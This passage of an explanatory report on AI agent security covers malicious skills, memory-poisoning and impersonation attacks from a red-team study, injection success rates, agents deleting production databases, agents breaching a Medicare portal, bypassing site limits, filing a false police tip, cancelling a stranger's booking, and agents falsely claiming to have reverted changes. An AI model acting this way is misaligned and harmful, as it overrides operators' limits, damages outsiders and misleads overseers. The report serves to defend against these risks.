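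The remaining two skills made money by directing agents' actions. One posed as an adviser on banks and brokerages. Its instructions were to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website and recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time, so checking the skill once would not have shown what it would recommend a month later.

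The other skill told agents to pay cryptocurrency into its operator's wallet. Once enough agents had joined, the operator could buy a new token at its lowest price, give some to the agents, and sell after their activity had attracted outside buyers. Because the scheme needed many agents, it is a particular risk for fleets. Unit 42 did not report how much anyone lost. OpenClaw deleted all five skills.

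Tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) carry a similar risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* describes how Ox Security, another vendor, studied 542,207 software components between July and October 2026. Among the components it had flagged as suspicious, Ox found hostile instructions in 22% of MCP servers and 26% of skills. The shares among all servers and skills would be much lower. Ox also found that 67% of MCP servers ran on the publisher's infrastructure, so customers could not verify the code.

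A company's agents usually share a library of tools and skills. This makes it easier to review each item once, but a bad update to an item reaches every agent that uses it.

### Stolen credentials

An attacker who steals an agent's credentials doesn't need to fool the model. The worst case here happened this way, in August 2025. Drift, Salesloft's AI chatbot for company websites, held tokens, a type of digital key, for its customers' accounts at Salesforce, where many companies store customer records and support cases.

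The attackers had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens, according to the law firm McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report that the attackers used the tokens from August 8 to at least August 18 to export large amounts of data, which they then searched for passwords and keys to other systems. Larsen, a Google analyst, said that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*.

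The attackers did real harm on a large scale by taking the chatbot's keys and using them with ordinary software, not by prompt injection.

Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, published a postmortem. The attacker first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on August 12 and spent several days learning how much data was there and how fast it could be copied. On August 17, the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft.

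Salesloft cut Drift's connections to Salesforce on August 20. That day it told customers to reconnect the two but didn't mention stolen tokens, according to Krebs on Security (2025). On August 23, six days after the theft, Cloudflare learned that it was affected. It found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text, replaced them all, and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

No security team can reliably stop a three-minute export by hand. An automatic block on unusually large exports would act faster. The best chance to stop the attackers was in the five days between the first login and the theft, but attackers who use their own agents could shorten that period.

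Each new agent may need keys to several systems. Twenty agents with five keys each have 100 keys between them, and after a theft the operator has to work out quickly which ones the attacker may hold. A supplier that stores keys for hundreds of customers is an even better target than a single operator, as the Drift theft showed.

### Agents of Chaos

In early 2026, Shapira and colleagues invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break six live agents. Each agent ran on OpenClaw on its own rented virtual machine, with persistent memory, email and a Discord account. It could run any command on its machine and rewrite its own instructions. Four agents (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) used the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.5, and two (Doug and Mira) used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, and most of the attackers had no authority over it.

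The paper describes eleven cases in which agents failed and five in which they resisted. All are demonstrations by researchers who wanted to find out what could go wrong rather than measure how often it would, so the cases do not give a failure rate.

Many of the attacks needed no technical skill. One researcher claimed to be short of time and persuaded an agent named Ash to list 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then hand over the full text of nine. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to reveal a Social Security number when asked for it directly, but then disclosed the whole email that contained it, together with bank and medical details.

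Ash also agreed to protect a secret that a stranger had emailed to it. It had no tool for deleting the message, so it reset its whole email setup, which cut it off from its owner's mail. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still in the online mailbox.

Another researcher changed his Discord display name to that of Ash's owner. In the original channel, Ash noticed that the account number was different and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, Ash had no record of that conversation and accepted him as the owner. The researcher got Ash to delete the files that held its memory and instructions, and to transfer administrator access. A copied Slack profile had similarly fooled Andon Labs' vending agents.

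#### Poisoned memory

A prompt injection that reaches an agent's memory can return in every later run, while an ordinary one may lose its effect when the conversation ends. In one case in the study, a researcher suggested that he and the agent Ash write a "constitution" for their Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, and the researcher could still edit the document.

He later added "holidays" when agents were supposed to behave in special ways. When he reminded Ash to check the date, it tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. He also planted a list of banned members, and Ash removed those people from the server. Anyone who inspected Ash's memory would have seen only a link to a set of rules that Ash had helped write.

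Ash then sent the link to Jarvis without being asked, which gave the researcher a possible way to influence a second agent. This is even easier when agents share one memory. If an attacker's email led a shop's customer service agent to record a false bank account for the kettle supplier, the purchasing and finance agents might use it months later. The operator would then have to delete the false record and find every payment based on it.

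#### False messages between agents

Agents often trust messages from other agents more than messages from strangers, so an attacker gains a lot by sending messages through an agent. After a two-week study ended, a researcher again posed as the owner of an agent named Ash. She described an invented emergency involving a named person and told Ash to warn everyone it could. Ash emailed its entire contact list and tried to post the accusation against that person on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Within minutes, people were asking about the message.

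A researcher also told two agents, Ash and Flux, to reply to each other's messages. They did so for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. That is little computing, but neither agent had a reason to stop, and a business may pay for hundreds of such exchanges without noticing.

A digital signature could show Jarvis that a message came from Ash, but not whether an attacker had fooled Ash first. For a risky request, the receiving agent also needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as an order record or the owner's approval.

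#### What the agents resisted

The agents recognised several attacks that looked more sophisticated. One refused to pass on a disguised message meant to spread from agent to agent. It decoded the hidden text and rejected fake administrator commands and instructions inside an image, across more than 14 variations. Agents also refused to forge an email's sender. Jarvis, which had given away private emails, refused to alter the stored copies even though it had access to the files.

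A researcher asked each of two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Mira did so and Doug refused. When the agents later exchanged summaries of their work, Doug pointed out the pattern of requests and Mira agreed to be more careful. A single agent could not have done this, but the channel that carried Doug's warning could just as easily have carried a false one.

The two agents also resisted an impersonation attempt, but the way they checked it was unreliable. A researcher emailed them claiming to be their real owner and saying that a thief had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents rejected the claim, then confirmed their decision by messaging the supposedly stolen Discord account. Each also treated the other's agreement as further evidence, although both had relied on that same account.

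Several researchers in the study tried to impersonate an owner before one succeeded, so a failed attack does not show that an agent was safe. Most of the serious failures involved agents running on Kimi K2.5, but the researchers did not give every agent the same tests, so the results can't be used to rank the two models. The agents also had far more freedom than a careful business would allow.

### How often injection works on current models

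AI companies publish some prompt-injection test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The figures below come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, from Cross for GPT-6 Sol, and from VentureBeat for Claude Opus 4.6. For Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan.

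| Model | Type of attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | Strong attacks | 4.7% on one try, 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | While writing code | 0% in 200 tries |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | While using a graphical interface, no extra safeguards | 17.8% on one try, 78.6% within 200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) | Direct | 0.05% |
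| GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) | Indirect | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol (October 2026) | Direct | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Sol (October 2026) | Indirect | 2.87% |

The tests differ, so the table cannot show which company's models are safest. The agent's task matters a great deal, since Opus 4.6 had no failures when working with code but failed often when using a graphical interface. Extra safeguards lowered its failure rate in the graphical interface from 78.6% to 57.1%.

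Newer models have continued to improve. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's system card, reports better resistance to indirect injection. But *FrontierBreach*, a test built around office work by the security vendor PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

A rate of 2.87% sounds low, but a fleet reads a lot of text. Suppose the shop's agents read 5,000 emails a week and one in 500 contains an injection, which makes ten attacks. If each has a 2.87% chance of working, the shop should expect 0.287 successful attacks a week (10 × 0.0287), or about 15 a year. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is:

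- in one week, with 10 attacks: 1 − 0.9713¹⁰ ≈ 25%
- in ten weeks, with 100 attacks: 1 − 0.9713¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Real attempts are not independent. If they were, Opus 4.5's 4.7% success rate for attacks on one try would imply 38% within ten tries and 99% within 100, but the measured figures were 33.6% and 63%. Attacks seem to fail almost every time on some tasks and succeed early on others. The 95% is therefore probably too high. If the average rate stays the same, the expected total is still 15 a year, but the successes would come in clusters, for instance when an attacker finds one email that works and sends it to every copy of the refund agent.

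The shop's true rate could be higher or lower than 2.87%. OpenAI's percentages measure attempts in its own test environments, and many real attackers will be less skilled than its automated attack tools. But a patient attacker can practise on the same public model and send the shop only the attacks that worked.

### Better models or less access?

The case for relying on better models is that they keep improving. OpenAI's reported rate for indirect attacks fell by about a quarter in roughly two months, between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, although the tests may have changed too. Vendo's rejection of the forged hotel letter at *Fortune* is another sign of progress.

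Training can also make agents safer without making them less useful. Help Net Security reports on PIPETTE, a training method from researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. It teaches a model to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. After this training, standard injection attacks on two small models succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. One of them, Qwen3-4B, also completed 65% of ordinary tasks, up from 62%.

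Limits on access can't entirely replace this kind of judgement. A refund agent has to be able to pay refunds, and a spending cap doesn't help it work out which customers are lying.

However, the same research shows how hard it is to train a model against every attack. Attackers that rewrote their injections about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks chosen as known weak spots. Training on more attacks did not reliably help. In one comparison, a model trained on 7,132 successful attacks failed on 19 of the 40 tasks under the worst new attack, while one trained on 4,282 failed on 11. Models trained on the larger collection did worse in three of the four setups tested. The researchers think this is partly because attack tools repeat the same few tricks in different words. A vendor's claim to have tested thousands of attacks may therefore be weak evidence that its model can resist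 new ones.

Shapira and colleagues warn that making agents more capable without solving the underlying problems may widen the safety gap. Some attacks bypass the model altogether. A perfect model would not have protected Drift's customers, because the thieves had the tokens.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether attacks can become rare enough for an operator to tolerate. That depends on what the agent can do. If each of the 15 successful attacks a year costs the shop one $42 refund, it loses $630 a year, which it might accept as shops accept some theft. If one attack instead gets the finance agent to pay a false $39,060 invoice, the shop loses as much as it would from 62 years of these refunds.

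For large or irreversible actions, operators currently have more reason to rely on access limits than on test results. Tests show only how a model handles attacks that someone has tried, whereas a payment system that blocks any transfer above $100 by the refund agent will also stop a large payment prompted by a new attack.

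## What damage have agents done without an attacker?

Several of the best-known accidents involved no attacker. An authorized user gave the agent a legitimate task, the agent chose a harmful way to do it, and its access allowed it. A limit that stops an attacker can also stop this kind of mistake. Many of these cases involve coding agents, which often work with the commands that create and delete databases and servers. A mistaken refund costs the kettle shop $42, but a deleted database could erase its record of every order.

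### A deletion during a code freeze

In an early example from July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit ran unauthorised commands and deleted a live database at SaaStr, a conference business. It did so during a code freeze, when nobody should change the working software. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), a study of coding agents' failures, briefly recounts the accident and cites a *Fortune* headline in which the agent afterwards apologised for a "catastrophic failure on my part".

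The agent could still change the database during the freeze. To enforce a freeze, an operator has to withdraw the agent's permission to make changes until the freeze ends. The apology does little to prevent another accident unless the harness saves a record of this one for later runs.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

An AI agent deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to April 24, 2026. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the company's founder, Jer Crane, identified the agent as the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6.

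The agent was doing a routine task when it ran into a problem with a credential, according to Particle News. It searched the files on the user's computer and found a token for Railway, the company that hosted the database. It sent Railway a single command to delete the volume that stored the data. The call took nine seconds, and Railway did not ask for confirmation.

Some Railway tokens work for one project, while others work for everything in a customer's account. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own report on the accident, Abdelwahab confirmed that this token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab also conceded that Railway had not made it obvious which kind to choose, and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

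Railway also gave people who deleted a volume on its website 48 hours to undo it, but when a program sent the same command through the API, the interface for other software, the deletion was immediate. Railway's staff knew about this difference. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on the company's help forum, a customer asked for help after losing a volume on April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS accident. An employee replied that API deletions were immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the website.

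The outage at PocketOS lasted more than 30 hours, and rental businesses had to reconstruct their reservations. Crane wrote that the call had also deleted the backups, but according to Abdelwahab, it only made them look unavailable on Railway's website. Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of a disaster, even for customers who never set up backups. It recovered all of PocketOS's data.

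Railway then changed the API so that every deletion waits 48 hours and the customer can undo it immediately. It also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to review how customers choose a token. The delay works whether the command comes from a person, a script or an agent. But someone has to notice the deletion within two days, and the service may be down until they do. An agent connected directly to a database can also erase its records without deleting the volume, and the delay doesn't prevent that.

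Crane blamed the coding agent, the hosting company's API and AI vendors in general, which in his view advertise safety before they have built it. Abdelwahab put more of the blame on the agent, which treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem, though nobody had told it to delete anything. Tom's Hardware read the Railway post as an admission of some fault. PocketOS also contributed, because the agent could read a file containing a token that gave access to the whole account.

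Crane also published a written explanation in which the agent said it had guessed instead of checking, had broken explicit rules against destructive actions without approval, and had not checked which environments the volume belonged to. Railway's record of the command and the token's permissions are better evidence than this explanation, because a model asked to explain a disaster writes a plausible account from the text in front of it, which may not match what produced the action.

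Railway now encourages customers to connect agents through its own tools. Abdelwahab claims that the fixed list of tools on its Model Context Protocol server makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue", but an agent could still use a permitted tool at the wrong time. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a post on Railway's forum, the customer johanstivenrengifo reported that the company's built-in agent was asked to analyse a connection error, but deleted the database and its disk and set up an empty replacement. The account is unconfirmed. Abdelwahab writes that the built-in agent holds destructive changes for the user to review, so the customer may have approved the deletion without realising what it would do.

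### The outage at Amazon Web Services

The cause of an earlier accident, at Amazon Web Services (AWS), is still in dispute. The *Financial Times* reported in *Amazon service was taken down by AI coding bot* (2026) that a service used by AWS customers was interrupted for 13 hours in mid-December 2025. Four people familiar with the matter told the paper that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. The agent had decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the computing set-up it was working in. According to PC Gamer, one source said the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening, and described such outages as "small but entirely foreseeable".

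Amazon published a reply the next day that blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of the company's 39 regions, and no customer had contacted Amazon about it. The Decoder reports that the region was in mainland China and that Amazon called the involvement of AI tools "a coincidence".

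An Amazon spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action, and that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* adds that Kiro normally needs two people to approve a change, but that it had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made too broad.

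Amazon and the *Financial Times* also disagree about whether this was the only outage. Several employees told the newspaper that it was the second recent disruption with an AI tool at its centre. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". The Decoder reports a narrower statement, that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", which does not rule out a problem elsewhere in the company. The newspaper later repeated, in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, that AWS had suffered at least two incidents linked to AI coding assistants.

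Amazon, which sells Kiro, and the newspaper's anonymous sources may both have reasons to slant their accounts. Gizmodo reports that Amazon's engineers resented pressure to use Kiro over rival tools, so some employees may have been glad to see it blamed. Amazon has not released its internal postmortem, which could settle much of the dispute.

Amazon's main change was to require peer review before anyone gets access to live systems. The Stack noted that the company did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers an agent's access. A colleague who approves an engineer's access may not see the commands that an agent later sends with it.

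### User error, agent error or both?

The newspaper's sources and Amazon mostly explained different parts of the AWS outage. The sources described how the deletion came to be chosen, while Amazon described why it was possible. Amazon's published reply does not deny that Kiro deleted and recreated the environment. The outage required both the engineer's extra permissions, without which the deletion would have failed, and Kiro's choice of deletion over a smaller repair, so "user error" does not rule out "agent error".

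Amazon's strongest argument is that the same thing could have happened with any tool, or by hand. Gizmodo answered that a person could have made the same error, but in this case an agent did. That is fair, but one outage is not enough to show whether agents make such errors more often than people do. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that they do.

Even if Amazon is right about that, broad permissions become more dangerous when agents do the work, because agents can complete many more tasks. Suppose an engineer makes one destructive choice in every 10,000 tasks and completes 1,000 tasks a year. If the engineer's permissions allow those choices, they would cause an accident about once every ten years. A fleet of agents with the same permissions and error rate that completes 50,000 tasks a year would cause about five accidents a year.

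The label an operator chooses also affects what it fixes. A company that blames the engineer will probably restrict the role's permissions, but may not fix an agent that treats deletion as an ordinary repair. A company that blames only the agent may change the model or its instructions, but leave the role's permissions too broad for the next agent. At PocketOS, the agent chose the deletion, the company had left the token where the agent could use it, and Railway, a supplier, carried out the command at once. A change by any of the three could have prevented most of the damage.

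In March 2026, an engineer at Meta followed an agent's mistaken advice and caused an incident in a live system. Restricting the agent's credentials can't prevent this kind of incident, because the person acting on the advice uses their own credentials. In principle the engineer is an approval gate, but only if they can check the advice before acting on it, which is hard for someone who asked the agent because they didn't know the answer.

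### Harm to people outside the business

Agents have also interfered with organisations that had nothing to do with the operator. Most of the cases that became public in 2026 arose in AI companies' own tests, and none arose in a customer's business. One came from an Anthropic researcher's internal work, and another from a man using an agent to book a gym class.

#### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI ran an internal evaluation that required an agent to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. In the early hours of June 19, Australian time, it moved to a statistics portal for Medicare, the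 country's public health insurance scheme.

The portal blocked some of the agent's requests, but the agent found a way around this. OpenAI told the agency that runs the site by email that the model had used the public reporting page, without an account or password, to make the server carry out its instructions. The model read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records, deleted data or kept a way to get back in.

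Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that deputy prime minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor". But prime minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable", and the government began a forensic investigation. It also asked for the data to be moved from the portal, an old system, to a better-protected one. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese said the investigation would examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

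OpenAI did not discover the break-in until August, during a review of billions of past runs, and told the agency on September 10, nearly twelve weeks after the break-in. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that a taskforce would consider whether anyone had broken the law. An ordinary company whose agent did the same might never find out, since few companies review old runs on that scale.

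#### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude models. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the cases much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed in July and September.

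Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes an evaluation in which Claude Mythos Preview met an error in a university's public analysis tool. The model found a script on the university's server that would return any file on request, used it to read the script's own code, and exploited a flaw in that code to run its calculations on the server. In another evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 took working access tokens from a file that a local government's property map sends to every visitor's browser, and used them to query the map's server directly.

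In a similar case from internal use, Mythos 5 was working for an Anthropic researcher when it learned that a state agency's public dashboard gives any visitor a token. It used one to search the underlying database without paying the usual fee. The data was public, and a casual observer might not call this a break-in, but the model got around the agency's decision to charge for that kind of access.

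Some agents seem to have wrongly submitted forms more out of confusion than persistence. Testers told Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final step of one form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it.

The most serious form submission went to the Philadelphia police. Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was about an unsolved homicide. On July 18 it submitted a tip as someone who remembered seeing a person matching the description near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. The model's instructions prohibited logging in or sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. Anthropic thought the model was producing sample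 content, not trying to deceive anyone. The police system marked the tip as spam, so no detective followed it up. The department still objected to an AI system posing as a person with knowledge of a homicide, and called the two-month delay in telling the city "unacceptable".

Anthropic responded by extending its ban on live internet access to all its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. It ended some evaluations and moved others offline. Its web tools now also try to detect and block this kind of behaviour, and they blocked all the reported cases in a test, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. Anthropic already knew about those cases when it tested the tools, so the result is a poor guide to how they will handle new workarounds.

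#### The gym class

Australia's ABC News first reported the case of a man named Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products to businesses and was trying out a personal agent. Other reporters also covered it, including Bonk (2026) in *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*. The agent used a Claude model and ran on OpenClaw, the open-source program that Shapira and colleagues also used. Andrew asked it to book a popular morning class, and it told him it could reserve places much further ahead than the gym allowed.

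Andrew then asked whether it could move him up the waiting list for another class, where he was fourth. The agent removed the person in first place, which moved Andrew to third. According to The Indian Express' *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system*, the agent said it had been testing whether the booking software checked who was cancelling a reservation, and had found that it did not. Andrew told it to undo the change, but the agent could not put the other member back. At his request, it wrote an email to the software's supplier describing the flaw.

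Andrew had asked whether something was possible, and the agent tested it on a stranger. A business agent could easily make the same mistake. If a shop's manager asks the purchasing agent whether the kettle supplier would accept a cancellation, the agent might cancel the order to find out.

Criminal law is also hard to apply to this case. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* points to three Australian offences that could cover this conduct, but all three require proof that a person knew the access or change was unauthorised. Andrew learned of the cancellation only after it happened. The article reports no charges.

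These cases don't show how often businesses' agent fleets harm outsiders. OpenAI's agent had fewer safeguards than its public models, so the test may exaggerate what a customer's agent would do. But AI companies found most of these cases by searching their own records, and the gym case became public because the user talked about it. A shop would have to look for similar cases before concluding it had none.

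### 547 failures that users reported

The largest collection of such accidents comes from Al Hasan and Biswas of Case Western Reserve University. They used 185 academic papers about the ways AI-written code goes wrong, narrowed down from 68,816. They also used 16,586 public reports that users had filed on GitHub about 13 AI models and coding tools, including Claude Code. Three language models voted on which reports described a safety failure, which left 789. Three people then read these and confirmed 547.

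Al Hasan and Biswas sorted the failures into 33 types. In trials, two newly trained annotators agreed closely with the lead researcher (kappa scores of 0.93 and 1.00). The table shows the four types the researchers call the top threats. Forgetting earlier context was reported 89 times, slightly more often than deception.

| Type of failure | Reports | Share of the 547 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
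| Constraint violation, or ignoring an explicit instruction | 221 | 40.4% | A user allowed only new code, and the agent changed an existing settings file |
| Destructive operation | 134 | 24.5% | An agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code |
| Authorisation bypass | 100 | 18.3% | An agent left its permitted folder and edited files in another project |
| Deception, or claiming something without evidence | 86 | 15.7% | An agent claimed to have reversed a change that was still there |

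One report can have several labels, so the shares are not parts of a single total, even though they add up to nearly 100%. In the first example, the agent ignored the instruction, falsely claimed to have reversed its change, and added code that crashed the live system. The label "deception" describes what the agent wrote, and the researchers do not claim that the agent intended to mislead anyone.

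Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the reports, or nearly 60%, as high or critical in severity. The incidents led to data loss in 170 cases and a security breach in 101. Some of the damage took a long time to appear. One developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a development dataset of only 35 MB. The agent chose a database designed for large companies, at $375 a month, and created other services the developer did not need, without warning about the cost. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30.

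Academic work had largely missed these failures. Only two of the 185 papers examined agents ignoring instructions, and none examined destructive operations. Researchers had focused much more on faults in model-written code, such as calls to software packages that do not exist, than on what agents do to the systems around them.

#### Why the reports can't give a failure rate

GitHub reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because users don't file one when an agent finishes a job properly, so the number of attempts is unknown. The 134 destructive operations would mean a rate of 1.34% if they came from 10,000 tasks, but about one in 750,000 if they came from 100 million. The count of failures is also incomplete, because users are more likely to report a lost database than a small unwanted edit, and companies often deal with accidents privately. The 60% share of severe cases therefore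 describes only what users chose to report, after the researchers removed bugs with no effect on operations.

For the same reason, the reports can't show which tasks are the most dangerous. Bug fixing and configuration accounted for over 65% of the incidents, but they may also be the tasks people most often give agents. Suppose agents cause 90 accidents while fixing 9,000 bugs, and 10 while moving 100 databases. Bug fixing would account for 90% of the accidents, even though it has a failure rate of 1%, compared with 10% for moving a database.

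Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge this limit, but some of their findings go beyond it. For example, they say that letting an agent change a codebase "significantly increases" the likelihood of a serious failure. Their study can't test this because it has no count of safe tasks, though the claim is plausible, since an agent that can only read files can't delete them.

Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. The number of labels for forgetting earlier context fell from 22 in September 2025 to 5 in January 2026. Models that can handle longer texts might explain the fall, but the reports do not consistently record which model was running. Many of the incidents also come from a few popular tools, so the counts can't be used to rank different companies' agents.

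### From an obstacle to an irreversible action

Several of the accidents happened the same way. The agent ran into an obstacle and improvised a workaround. Its access was broad enough for the workaround to succeed, and the result was hard or impossible to reverse.

The PocketOS incident follows this pattern closely, from the credential problem to the deleted volume. One of the GitHub reports starts the same way. A developer asked an agent to debug part of a program that was returning an authorisation error. The agent searched the developer's computer for credentials, found some in a settings file and put them into a request, which exposed them in an outside service's logs. Nobody lost any data, but the developer could not undo the exposure and could only replace the credentials. The agent that read files on the Medicare portal deleted nothing, but what it did could not be undone either.

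An agent can have access that its operator never gave it. In the gym case, Andrew's agent could cancel other members' bookings because the gym's software didn't check who was cancelling.

Other cases fit this pattern less well. Public accounts of the AWS outage do not identify the issue Kiro was trying to fix. The oversized cloud database and the false police tip involved no obstacle, though in the police case the instructions had a gap. An operator who watched only for agents working around a refusal would miss both the database and the tip.

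Training may partly explain the improvising. A model that gets past a broken tool and finishes its task may score better than one that stops, even if the workaround was improper. Anthropic found training environments that rewarded models for working around tool restrictions, and is removing or fixing them. Al Hasan and Biswas saw a similar pattern in 122 of their reports, where the agent removed the sign of a problem and left the cause. In one, an agent commented out the code that produced errors, so the program no longer ran the checks.

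One mistake can also lead to more. Abdelwahab observes that a person who realises they have made a mistake usually stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and may make things worse. Another GitHub report describes an agent that found a process overloading the computer and responded by starting more servers.

Al Hasan and Biswas recommend that agents check a system's current state before changing it, support any claim to have finished with evidence such as a record of the commands, and stop if they cannot verify their work. They also recommend tighter permissions and a way to roll back for riskier tasks. These recommendations follow sensibly from the reports, but the researchers did not test whether following them would have prevented the accidents.

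An agent that stops at every small problem loses much of its value. If a web page fails to load, the kettle shop's purchasing agent should probably try again or look for the same price elsewhere. But if the payment system rejects its credential, the agent should not look for another credential, because the rejection may be a limit that someone set on purpose. It should leave the order unpaid and tell an employee.

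## How do operators limit what each agent can do?

An operator can instruct an agent never to pay an unknown supplier, and the agent will usually comply. If the payment system also blocks unknown suppliers, the payment fails even when the agent has misread a file, lost track of the rule or acted on a forged email. Operators can place such limits at several points between an agent's decision and its effect, and each limit stops only some kinds of harm.

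### The Five Eyes guidance

The main official statement on these limits is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026. Six security agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) co-wrote it. It sorts the risks into five groups and illustrates each with a scenario.

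| Risk group | What can go wrong | Scenario in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its job needs | An attacker takes over a purchasing agent that can reach money, email and contracts |
| Design and configuration | The operator sets up the system carelessly | A support agent keeps using permissions that the system checked only at start-up |
| Behaviour | An agent does something harmful in pursuit of a goal or at a user's request | An agent that installs security updates also deletes the firewall logs because a user asked |
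| Structural | Errors and attacks spread between connected agents and tools | Agents replan until they strain the system, then accept each other's invented results |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace what caused an outcome | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and their separate logs do not show where the error began |

The agencies recommend that each agent have its own identity and only the access its task needs. Credentials should expire when the task is complete, and a central service should check each request. Operators should isolate agents, prevent them from altering logs, and make them stop and call a person when they are unsure. The operator, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

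The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They suggest starting small and asking whether a company could simplify or drop a repetitive task instead of giving it to an agent.

This advice is hard to apply because the guidance sets no threshold for low risk. An agent that pays a $42 refund handles a small sum but reads customers' names and addresses, so a strict reader might rule out most customer service. The same document recommends that several agents and a person approve "high stakes" actions. Operators who kept to low-risk tasks would rarely need such approval, so the agencies probably expect many to go further than they advise. The guidance also lists more than a hundred recommendations without ranking them or measuring what they prevent, which gives a small shop little help in choosing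 where to start.

### One payment, limit by limit

Suppose the kettle shop's purchasing agent tries to pay a supplier $2,100 for 100 kettles. The payment system first has to identify the agent making the request. Some operators let agents log in with an employee's account, which is quick to set up. But *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) points out that the logs will then attribute the agent's actions to the employee. If an agent has its own identity, the operator can list it on a register of approved agents, and the payment system can refuse any agent that isn't on the register.

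The agent also has to prove its identity. A name in a message is not enough because anyone can copy it, as a researcher did with an agent owner's Discord profile. Oswal and Cadeddu's company, Aurite AI, is testing a system with a few customers. In it, the computing platform issues the agent a credential based on where the agent is running and under which account.

That credential expires within minutes, so a thief has little time to use it. The thieves who took the Drift chatbot's tokens used them for at least ten days. Short-lived credentials would have forced them to keep stealing new ones, though an attacker who still controls the agent's machine may be able to keep stealing them. A technique called DPoP ties a token to its holder, so a thief can't simply use a copy, according to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*.

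A credential should also grant only the access a task needs. The token the PocketOS agent found covered a whole account, far more than the agent's task required. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes that operators can already issue short-lived, tightly limited tokens. But many still grant broad access based on job role, even after they move to modern systems.

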